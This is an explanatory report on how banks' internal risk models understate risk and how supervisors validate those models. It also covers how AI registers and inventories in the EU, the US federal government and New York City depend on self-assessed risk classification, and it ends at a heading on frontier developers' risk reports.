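Banks can honestly disagree about a borrower's risk, so differing estimates do not by themselves show bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large US banks and also found widely varying estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Plosser and Santos's result looks like under-reporting because the estimates correlate with a bank's own capital.

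### Choosing a lenient method

A bank can lower its reported risk without entering false numbers in its model, because regulators let it choose among several methods. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, records the methods that 17 large banks used from 2002 to 2019 to forecast trading losses.

A bank can simulate future markets by replaying past price movements or by generating many random scenarios, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. Monte Carlo gave risk figures about 10 percent higher. Banks also choose how much history to use. The rules required at least one year, and banks that used more reported about 50 percent more risk. The capital required for trading depends directly on these figures, so the choice of method can matter as much as any input to the model.

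Banks with low equity were about 30 percent less likely to choose a conservative method. However, they seem to have picked the stricter option when forecasting losses over ten days. Banks could forecast these losses directly or scale up a one-day forecast, and scaling up gave figures about 13 percent higher. The low-equity banks were less likely to use the direct method.

The lenient methods led to few breaches outside turbulent periods, so the ordinary penalties would rarely have caught them. In a later version of the study, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add that banks using the more lenient simulation method had higher actual trading risk but reported less.

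The rules allowed all of these methods. Regulators could reduce the problem by prescribing in more detail how banks measure risk, much as a capability test for AI models needs a minimum token limit. But banks would then end up with similar models. Mariathasan and colleagues already see banks' choices converging, and warn that the whole system becomes more vulnerable if every bank's model misses the same risks.

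### When a coarse rule beats a precise one

Basel II replaced a coarse rule with a more accurate one, yet banks held less capital than regulators intended. Behn and colleagues summarise a 2001 argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a coarse rule can be better when a precise one is hard to enforce. A coarse rule treats unlike cases alike, so it is often wrong, but it gives companies fewer chances to misreport.

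Suppose a safe loan needs €4 of capital, a risky loan needs €12, and a bank has equal numbers of each. A precise rule requires exactly those amounts. A coarse rule requires €8 for every loan, which is €4 too much for a safe loan and €4 too little for a risky one.

Now suppose the bank can pass off a share *q* of its risky loans as safe. Each of these has €8 too little capital under the precise rule, so the average shortfall on risky loans is 8*q*. If a euro of missing capital does three times as much harm as a euro of unnecessary capital, the harm for each pair of loans is:

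- precise rule: 3 × 8*q* = 24*q*;
- coarse rule: 3 × 4 + 4 = 16.

The coarse rule does less harm once *q* is above two-thirds. If missing and unnecessary capital were equally harmful, the coarse rule would never be better, however much the bank cheated. Which rule is better therefore depends on how many cases companies can misreport and how much worse it is to require too little than too much, as well as on whether they cheat.

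The calculation leaves out the cost of running a precise rule. Many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors have to follow them all. Only large banks could afford the German approach, and they expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to smaller banks after the reform.

It also leaves out how banks respond to a coarse rule. Basel I required the same capital for every ordinary company loan, but riskier borrowers paid more interest, so banks had a reason to replace safe borrowers with risky ones. A capital requirement that looked adequate for an average loan could then become too low for the loans banks actually made. Basel II did encourage banks to lend more to firms with low reported risk, as regulators had hoped, but banks also understated the risk of these loans the most.

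Behn and colleagues expect that the bias would shrink if supervisors wrote the models themselves, but they doubt it would disappear. Banks would learn which borrowers' risk the official model understated and lend more to them. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their findings support simpler rules with less discretion, but they did not weigh the capital shortfall against the benefits of extra lending, so the study does not prove that Germany should have kept fixed weights.

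### The output floor

The Basel Committee settled on a compromise in 2017. Banks may still use their own models, but an "output floor" limits how much capital they can save. If *M* is a bank's total risk-weighted lending and trading according to its own models, and *S* is the total under the standard method, the bank must use whichever is larger:

*M* or 72.5% × *S*

For an unsecured company loan with a standard weight of 100 percent, the standard method requires €8 per €100, so the floor is €5.80. If a bank held only the safest group of German loans, its own estimates would require €1.90. The floor would raise this to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. A bank at the floor would gain nothing by lowering its estimates further.

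The floor would correct less of the under-reporting on riskier loans. A bank with only the third group would need €6.70 by its own estimates, which is already above the floor, although actual defaults implied €9.40. Because the floor applies to a bank's total, high requirements on some loans can also offset low ones on others. A bank that held equal amounts of all four groups would need an average of €6.50 by its own estimates, so the floor would not affect it, even though actual defaults implied €9.40.

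The floor also affects honest banks with very safe loans. A bank whose true requirement was €3 would still need €5.80, and would have less reason to keep its lending so safe. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by misreporting, but it brings back some of the drawbacks of a coarse rule. The Committee also set minimum values for some of the estimates used in the models, which prevents banks from reporting implausibly low probabilities of default for individual borrowers.

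The European Union began phasing in the output floor in January 2025. The floor started at 50 percent and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has scheduled its own version to begin in January 2027.

American regulators proposed a different solution on 19 March 2026. The largest US banks currently calculate their capital requirements by both a standard and a model-based method. The proposal would replace this with a single approach for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). These banks could no longer use their own models to set capital for loans or for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. Understating a borrower's probability of default would then no longer lower a bank's capital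 requirement.

The proposal did not set a deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). It was still not final on 1 December, when the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said she expected to finish it soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Trading is the exception because banks could still use their own models for market risk, the risk of losses from price movements. They would therefore keep much of the incentive that Begley and colleagues studied. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* explains that the American proposal also rejects the output floor for market risk, so no floor would limit the savings.

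## How well banks' models are validated

The banks that underestimated their risk used models that supervisors had approved and that the banks were supposed to check themselves. This internal check, called validation, should catch both deliberate and accidental errors.

### What a validator does

SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators, divides validation into three parts. A bank might use a model to estimate how likely small businesses are to default on a loan within a year.

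The validator checks whether the reasoning behind the model is sound, which the regulators call conceptual soundness. The validator asks why the developers chose their data and assumptions, where they relied on judgement and how they tested the result. If they used only loans from years of economic growth, the model may underestimate defaults in a recession even if its arithmetic is correct. Some models, including many machine-learning systems, have no theory that a person can easily inspect, so it may be more practical to study which inputs most affect the output, or to compare the model with another one.

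Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave 5,000 borrowers an average default probability of 2 percent. The bank should then expect about 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance will usually keep the number between 80 and 120, and 130 defaults would be strong evidence that the model is too optimistic. With only 100 borrowers, the bank would expect two defaults, but even if the model were right, there would be about a one in seven chance of four or more. The comparison is therefore a weak test when a bank has few loans of a certain kind. Defaults also cluster in recessions, which makes the comparison even less certain.

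Once the model is in use, the bank's staff keep checking whether it still works as products, customers and markets change. A model built on loans to shops may fail when the bank starts lending to software companies. The bank can then rebuild the model or adjust its output by hand, which bankers call an overlay.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the regulators accept that a bank may sometimes need a model urgently. In that case, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The regulators also warn that a lot of risk can remain even after rigorous validation, partly because staff can misuse a sound model.

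### Who should do the checking

A validator who helped build a model, or whose bonus depends on it, has a reason to approve it. Under the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to have no role in building or using the model and no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically. The regulators already considered separate reporting lines helpful but not sufficient, and wanted to judge independence by what validators did.

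SR 26-2 loosens this further. The quality of validation now depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". The regulators still want independent reviewers and still mention conflicts of interest between the groups that build and validate models, but they dropped the general expectation that validators take no part in building or using the model.

This has some merit, because at a small bank the only person who understands a model may be the one who built it, and a separate department that doesn't understand it offers little protection. The drawback is that an examiner has to redo part of a review to judge its rigour, but can check an organisation chart in minutes.

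Banks had been making validation more independent. RMA found that 85 percent of institutions kept validation inside an independent control group in 2024, up from 64 percent in 2022. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 89 percent had model risk staff reporting to such a group, but only 54 percent of respondents thought their institution understood the importance of independence very well or extremely well. ProSight did the survey before SR 26-2 appeared, so the results don't show whether banks have used the new freedom. Most banks in Risk.net's 2026 study expected supervisors to ease scrutiny of model risk in the United States and tighten it in Europe, according to *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*.

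### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. One trader there built up such large positions that others in the market called him the "London Whale". A task force at the bank and a US Senate subcommittee, which reported on the losses in January and March 2013 respectively, both examined a new value-at-risk model that the office had started using in late January 2012.

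The office had recently been exceeding its value-at-risk limit. According to the Senate investigators, the new model cut the office's reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back within the limit without any sales. The task force found that the developer had never built a value-at-risk model.

JPMorgan had a separate group to review models, and it noticed a serious weakness in how staff calculated the figure. They copied data between spreadsheets, which the reviewers described as "error prone". The reviewers also had only limited back-testing (a comparison of forecasts with actual results) because the office lacked the data for more. The bank approved the model anyway, and the office never automated the calculation as it was supposed to.

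In May, after the losses had grown, the bank looked again and found a mistake in a spreadsheet. To measure how much a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110:

- intended: (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%
- actual: (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The model therefore treated these movements as half their true size. The task force concluded that this had probably lowered the value at risk.

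The reviewers had missed the faulty formula but correctly identified the process that made such a mistake likely. Their warning did no good because nobody made the office act on it. Some of the office's own risk managers also felt they lacked the independence to challenge the traders. SR 26-2 similarly lets a bank use a model before validation is complete, which depends just as much on somebody following up.

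An accurate model might not have prevented the losses, since managers had plenty of other signals. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. It also found that JPMorgan had told its supervisor, the OCC, about the new model and the lower figures it would produce, and that the OCC did not question them.

### The ECB's review of 65 banks

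The JPMorgan case concerns one model at one bank. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has much broader evidence from a review it launched in 2016. It was worried that banks' models produced different capital requirements for reasons unrelated to risk.

From 2017 to 2019, inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, 161 covered models for credit risk, 31 market risk and 8 counterparty risk, which is the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract fails to pay. The ECB could not examine every credit model, so it chose the most important ones. Its results therefore cover the models that banks and supervisors had most reason to get right.

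The inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). About 30 percent were severe, meaning in the top two of four grades for their actual or potential effect on a bank's finances, capital, governance or control of risk. That is roughly 29 findings per investigation, almost nine of them severe, though the true averages are slightly lower because the total includes a separate review of banks' general practices.

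The table shows how often inspectors made at least one severe finding on the main subjects.

| Subject | Share with a severe finding |
|---|---|
| Retail and small-business loans: probability of default | 67% of investigations |
| Retail and small-business loans: loss after default | 95% of investigations that examined it |
| Loans to larger companies and banks, and specialised lending: default and loss estimates | 96% of investigations |
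| Market risk: value-at-risk method | About 60% of investigations |
| Market risk: losses from defaults and rating downgrades | Just over 80% of banks with such models |
| Counterparty risk: validation and governance | 60% of investigations |

Banks were better at calculating default rates than at measuring the resulting losses. For retail and small-business loans, more than 70 percent of investigations had no severe finding on how the bank calculated default rates. Every investigation had at least one finding on how the bank calculated its past losses.

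Losses are harder to measure because a bank may spend years recovering money from a borrower. Suppose a borrower defaults on €100, and the bank immediately spends €5 on lawyers and recovers €60 three years later. If the bank ignores the delay and the legal costs, the loss looks like 40 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the recovery was worth €51.80 at the time of default, so the loss including legal costs is about 53 percent. Required capital rises in proportion to the estimated loss, so the simpler calculation would reduce required capital by a quarter.

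The lack of data was worse for loans to large companies and other banks, which seldom default. Some banks could not find representative data, and some did not base their loss estimates on actual losses at all. Mistakes are hardest to find through outcomes analysis in these cases, and the ECB often restricted how banks could use the models.

All eight of the review's counterparty investigations also produced findings on validation and governance. In the review of general practices, the work and organisation of banks' internal validators and the way banks managed changes to their models were two of the three subjects with the most findings. The counts do not separate faults that validators had missed from faults they had reported but the bank had not fixed. JPMorgan's experience suggests that reported faults left unfixed can be just as damaging as missed ones.

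### What the corrections were worth

The ECB estimated that its restrictions, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would add about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, a 12 percent increase on the assets covered by the models it examined. At the basic requirement of 8 percent, the banks would need €22 billion more capital.

This figure leaves out much of the follow-up. The ECB also ordered banks to correct particular faults, and it could not predict the effect on capital because each bank could choose how to comply. But some of the €275 billion comes from model changes, which banks may have wanted for reasons other than an error. The increase is much smaller than the capital shortfall that Behn and colleagues calculated for German loans, but they compared estimates with actual defaults, whereas the ECB checked whether models met the rules.

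The number of findings probably makes the models look worse than they were. National supervisors had interpreted some rules differently before the ECB took over, and other rules had been unclear, so a bank could break them in good faith. Some findings concerned rules that were still drafts. The ECB thought that banks could generally build adequate models for retail and small-business loans, and concluded that all the banks could keep using internal models to calculate their capital.

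The ECB attached conditions to that permission. Of the 253 decisions it issued or prepared, 74 percent restricted or modified the use of a model, for instance by barring its use for certain loans or raising one of its estimates. Banks had 12 to 18 months to carry out more than 40 percent of the ECB's orders, less than a year for a quarter of them, and longer for the rest. The restrictions kept capital at a reasonable level in the meantime. Without them, some banks would have continued to hold too little capital for a year or two.

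Where banks were free to design their own method, the ECB often told them to document, analyse and justify it better. It was more likely to order a change where the rules were more prescriptive, as with the calculation of default rates. An inspector can easily show that a bank has broken a precise rule, but will struggle to prove that a permitted choice was wrong. Discretion therefore makes models harder to validate, as well as giving banks more room to understate risk.

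### Staff and workload

The review took three years of inspections even though the ECB had left out most of the less important credit models. Banks are also short of people in their own validation departments. In RMA's 2024 survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had 115 validators on average and wanted another 18, which left them about 14 percent below the number they considered ideal. Department heads usually want more staff, so this may overstate the need. But respondents also reported gaps in skills, and 56 percent said a lack of talent kept them from expanding validation. Cost was the most common obstacle, at 69 percent.

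Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* reports that banks are giving their model risk departments more AI to oversee without more resources. The banks that complained to Risk.net about validating low-risk models also feared that their teams could not meet all the demands on them, according to *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*.

By a rough calculation, RMA's average bank, with 175 models split evenly among three tiers, would do roughly 60 validations a year, about 12 of them on low-risk models. If it dropped those 12 and did 12 more in its top tier instead, it could validate each top-tier model every 17 months rather than every two years. The real gain would be smaller because low-risk models usually need less thorough validation. The complaint is fair, but low-risk models account for only a fifth of the validations at such a bank.

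Banks could also cut the lighter annual reviews, but almost 90 percent of RMA's respondents had discovered issues through them, and 68 percent said a review had sometimes led to an immediate validation.

More validation staff would help less where banks don't act on their findings. In ProSight's survey, 40 percent said their institution would stop using a model after a sufficiently severe finding until the problem was fixed. Risk.net found that banks validate models thoroughly before first use but often improvise when a model later breaches its limits. Many had no documented plan for the failure of a top-tier model.

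### Models that vendors will not explain

Banks buy many of their models. In ProSight's survey, 88 percent of institutions outsourced at least part of building, running or checking models. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand and validate a model it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code, data or method secret.

Validators rarely get enough information from vendors to judge whether the reasoning behind a model is sound. In RMA's 2024 survey, 3 percent of respondents said that vendors explained the opaque components of their products very well. In 2026, ProSight found that 2 percent of respondents thought vendors did this very or extremely well. RMA's respondents most often found vendors' documents lacking on a product's assumptions and limitations (70 percent), its data and inputs (68 percent) and its design (66 percent). A validator needs all three to make that judgment.

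Asking the vendor seldom helped. About 65 percent of respondents tried to make up for the gaps in other ways, such as comparing the product with another model, monitoring it more closely or limiting its use. These methods can show that a model has started to perform badly, but they are less likely to reveal that it will fail under conditions the bank has not yet seen.

Banks have little power to demand more from vendors. Over three years, 96 percent of ProSight's respondents had not ended any vendor relationship because of poor model risk practices. Will Kutteh, who directs the ProSight group behind the survey, says building their own replacements can be too expensive for banks. Banks could insist on better documents when they sign a contract, but only a third of RMA's respondents did so always or most of the time. Banks usually can't rely on someone else's validation either, since almost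 half of ProSight's respondents said that no more than a tenth of their vendors supplied evidence of an independent one. When documents were inadequate, 10 percent accepted the vendor's assurance that the model was valid.

### Checks on AI tools

Banks validate AI less consistently. In 2024, 44 percent of RMA's survey respondents said they always validated their AI and machine-learning tools, and 12 percent said they never did. Most respondents (61 percent) saw no difference between these tools and classic models when it came to validation.

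ProSight's 2026 results show that validation depends heavily on the label a bank gives a system. When institutions classified AI as a model, 87 percent validated it at least sometimes. When they put it in a separate AI inventory, 42 percent never validated it, and when they classified it as a tool, 60 percent never did. Some of this difference makes sense, because banks may reserve the label "model" for more important systems. But a bank can also avoid validation by choosing another label, and listing a system in an AI inventory does not ensure that anyone checks it.

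Banks mostly rely on employees to review what AI produces. This was the most common control in ProSight's survey, used by 71 percent of institutions. By comparison, 22 percent tested whether outputs were reasonable, and 10 percent measured how often a system made things up. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that few banks formally evaluate whether human review works. An employee who approves hundreds of fluent drafts a day may stop reading them carefully, and most banks would have no test to detect this.

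Some banks have begun to use one language model to grade the output of another. This could relieve the shortage of validators, but few banks let the grading model approve a system on its own.

### What a listing is worth without a good check

A model inventory records facts, such as each model's name, owner and use, and judgements, such as its risk tier and whether it passed validation. Weak validation can make the judgements misleading but has little effect on the accuracy of the facts.

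Suppose a supervisor sees a list of 100 models, 30 of which have a severe fault. The banks' validators catch half of the faulty models and pass all the sound ones. Of the 85 models that pass, 15 are faulty, so knowing that a model has been validated lowers the chance that it has a severe fault from 30 percent to about 18 percent. That is useful but far from reassuring. If the supervisor stops looking at models that have passed, they will miss 15 of the 30 faulty ones.

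The facts are still useful because they let someone else check the models later. The ECB could decide where to send its inspectors because it had a list of the models banks were using and knew how important each one was. When the inspectors found a fault, the ECB knew which bank to restrict.

Listing a model is much less useful if nobody follows it up, as the OCC's handling of JPMorgan's model shows. A supervisor can make follow-up easier by requiring each entry to record who checked the model, what they tested and which problems remain open. With such an entry, the OCC could have seen in early 2012 that a model that had just halved the Chief Investment Office's reported risk still ran on spreadsheets that the bank's own reviewers distrusted.

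## AI registers that depend on assessed risk

When a bank assigns a model too low a risk tier, the model stays in the inventory, where someone can still find the mistake. If a public register uses risk as its trigger, the same mistake can keep a system off the register. It therefore matters who judges the risk and whether they must record a decision not to register.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

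An annex to the EU's AI Act lists the uses that lawmakers considered dangerous enough to register. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the justice system and elections. The annex names particular uses within each area, so in employment it covers software that filters job applications but not software that books meeting rooms. The European Commission must review the list every year and can amend it without new legislation.

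The registration rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*, requires a provider to register itself and its system before selling the system or putting it into service. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead, and entries on policing and migration go in a non-public part of the database.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what an entry must contain. The provider gives its contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the data and logic it uses, and the countries where it is available. The provider also attaches instructions for use, except in policing and migration. Public bodies that use a high-risk system add their own entry, with a summary of how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

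Classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The same language model could summarise the news or rank job applicants, but only ranking applicants is on the list of high-risk uses. If a developer sells the model as a general assistant and an employer turns it into a recruitment tool, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including registration. Officials may find this hard to notice because the employer has not bought anything that looks like recruitment software.

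### How a provider can exempt its own system

A system can have a listed use and still escape the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 6* lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights if the system is meant to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
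- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents that an official will then read.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or performance at work. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore cannot qualify. A tool that only copies qualifications from CVs into a table might qualify, because it only prepares for the recruiter's decision. But if the tool leaves out foreign degrees that it doesn't recognise, the recruiter may reject good applicants without knowing about the omission.

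The condition about past decisions also lets a safeguard affect the classification, because proper human review can keep a system out of the high-risk category. Most banks do not let safeguards affect the tiers they set, and few of them test whether human review of AI works.

Providers do not need an official's approval to use the exemption. They must write down their assessment before release, give it to the authorities on request and register the system as exempt. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the procedure for challenging these assessments. A national authority can evaluate a system that it thinks a provider has wrongly exempted and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Authorities can use the register to choose which exempted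 systems to evaluate.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission argued in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national governments, that this would reduce paperwork while leaving strong safeguards in place. Providers would still have to document their reasons for treating a system as exempt, but they could not face penalties for failing to register it. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, had campaigned for the change.

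The opponents included 60 civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals who warned in a joint letter that companies would in effect regulate themselves. One signatory, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports this warning in its article *AI Omnibus* (2026) and cites the Commission's own estimate that a company would save about €100 by not registering.

At that price, registration does not need to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. If one exemption in a hundred is wrong, providers spend €10,000 on registration for each wrong exemption. The register is worth that cost if it lets officials prevent more than €10,000 of harm per wrong exemption, on average. This estimate leaves out the officials' time, and the register has no benefit if nobody checks the entries.

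The European Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register these systems but shortened the entry. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It deletes two items from the original list, which appears in Statewatch's *Annex II*: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the countries where it is available. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on.

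A member of the public will therefore see that a company considers its recruitment tool "preparatory", but not why. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that researchers and affected people will have less information for judging whether companies classify their systems correctly. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) adds that systems will be hard to track across countries. The change matters less to the authorities, who can still ask for the full assessment. But an entry will not show an official in Portugal whether the system is on sale there, which makes it harder to decide which assessments to request.

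### When registration begins

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the rules for classifying the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The registration duty is in a different section of the same chapter, which the amendment does not postpone, so the duty has formally applied since August 2026. But the exemption and the definition of a high-risk system are both in Article 6, which will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* notes. Until then, a provider has no applicable rule for classifying its system as high-risk or exempt. The most sensible reading is that both kinds of registration will become compulsory on 2 December 2027.

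The register will also be incomplete at first, because a high-risk system already on the market by then will come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The provider may keep selling new copies of the same type. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore sell it for years without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

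### Whether companies can classify their systems

Nobody has yet used the EU's classification rules in practice, but researchers have tested them. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes AI in business, applied drafts of the Act to more than 100 systems for use in companies. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk. The other 40 percent were unclear, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, which are among the areas where misclassification could do the most harm.

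This probably overstates the difficulty for providers. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* explains that some cases were unclear because the researchers lacked details about the system that its provider would have. The systems came mainly from industry. The analysis also did not consider the exemption, which could settle some unclear cases but gives providers four new conditions to interpret.

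The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a larger study with fewer unclear cases, examined 628 German start-ups and could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11 percent. Of the rest, 48.3 percent were low-risk, 26.3 percent had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and 25.4 percent were high-risk. Depending on how the 69 are classified, 23 to 34 percent of all 628 start-ups were high-risk.

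When the Commission proposed the Act, it was estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements. The start-ups are a poor test of that figure because they don't represent all the AI in use, and many ordinary business tools don't come from start-ups. Still, the register may be longer than lawmakers expected.

Better guidance could mean fewer unclear cases. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples from various sectors, and took comments until 23 June, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) discuss how human involvement affects classification and how to treat an AI system that is part of a larger one. The guidelines are not binding, so a provider can still defend a different interpretation.

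### The US federal inventory

American federal agencies list their uses of AI before judging the risk. A 2020 law and a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget require them to publish an inventory at least once a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*. Each entry is a use, so one model can appear several times.

Under the memo, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo also lists purposes it presumes are high-impact. An agency can decide that a particular use for one of these purposes doesn't meet the definition if it documents the decision. For example, an agency might argue that a fraud score is only one of many things its investigators consider. Whether the score is a "principal" basis then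 depends on how the investigators work, which an outsider can't learn from a description of the software.

OMB published the latest inventory, for 2025, on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, about half. The rest were at other stages, so the total is not a count of AI systems in use.

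The growth rate is also uncertain. Both outlets compare the new total with 1,757 uses in 2024, an increase of 105 percent. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* puts the 2024 total at 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, which would make the increase 69 percent. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of agencies. The average number of uses per agency rose by about a quarter, from 52 to 64, although the agencies that joined may be smaller than the others.

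In April 2026 agencies had to bring high-impact uses into line with minimum standards for managing risk or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from particular uses. The timing is suspicious because keeping the label now meant having to meet the standards. But a deadline also prompts staff to read a definition carefully for the first time, so some of the changes may have been right.

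Because uses are listed before they are labelled, a use that loses its label stays in the inventory. A journalist can then compare two versions and ask the agency why it removed the label. If only labelled uses were listed, the entry would have disappeared.

The Justice Department acknowledges that its AI inventory is incomplete because of legal and policy restrictions on sharing information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The FBI, which is part of the department, listed 50 uses in 2025, up from 19 the year before, and marked nine as high-impact, including facial recognition. The uses the department withholds may well include some of the most sensitive.

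Earlier reviews found more ordinary faults. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University reported in December 2022 that roughly half or more of the agencies had not published an inventory. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 15 of the 20 agencies with reported uses had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Some had left out required information, and some had listed software they later decided was not AI. These reviews predate the current memo, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also calls for better inventories.

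The agencies had little money at stake, since listing a use did not raise their costs the way a higher risk estimate raises the capital a bank must hold. Most of their lists still had errors. Carelessness and unclear definitions can therefore make a register inaccurate even when no one is trying to hide anything.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an employer using such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Although the law does not create a register, it shows what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies and don't have to report their decision.

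The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a simple output such as a score. This technique test is very broad, so coverage usually depends on whether the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

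Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight in a hiring decision, and interviews and experience 30 percent each. The tool is covered. If the employer lowers the score to 33 percent and raises interviews to 34 and experience to 33, the tool is no longer covered, although almost the same people will get the jobs. Most recruiters do not use written weights, so an employer can honestly be unsure whether its tool is covered, and an outsider has almost nothing to check.

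For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of New York City's Local Law 144, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Bommasani and colleagues describe the "null compliance" with this law in their report for California.

An employer without a public audit may have broken the law, but it may also use no such tool, or use one that falls outside the definition. The 18 audits are consistent with very different rates of compliance, depending on how many of the employers used a covered tool:

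| Employers using a covered tool | Number of employers | Share with a public audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 20% | about 78 | 23% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |

Compliance with the law may have been almost complete or almost nonexistent. The table treats all 18 employers as required to publish an audit, but some may have done so voluntarily.

The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the students, but the gap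 suggests that the city was missing violations that a more careful reviewer could at least have suspected.

In a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the Comptroller noted that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The city also handled complaints badly. Even if handled well, complaints would have been a weak check, because a rejected applicant who received no notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

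The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who advise employers, see the audit as a sign that regulation will become stricter. The city has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders research into how such tools affect employees.

More inspections would help, but the city could also require employers above a certain size to declare whether they use hiring software and, if they think the law doesn't apply, explain why. Failing to file a declaration would then be a violation, and a false declaration would leave a record. The EU's duty to register exempted systems works similarly, but a provider that decides its system's use is not on the list, or that its software is not AI, would register nothing.

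### Frontier developers' risk reports

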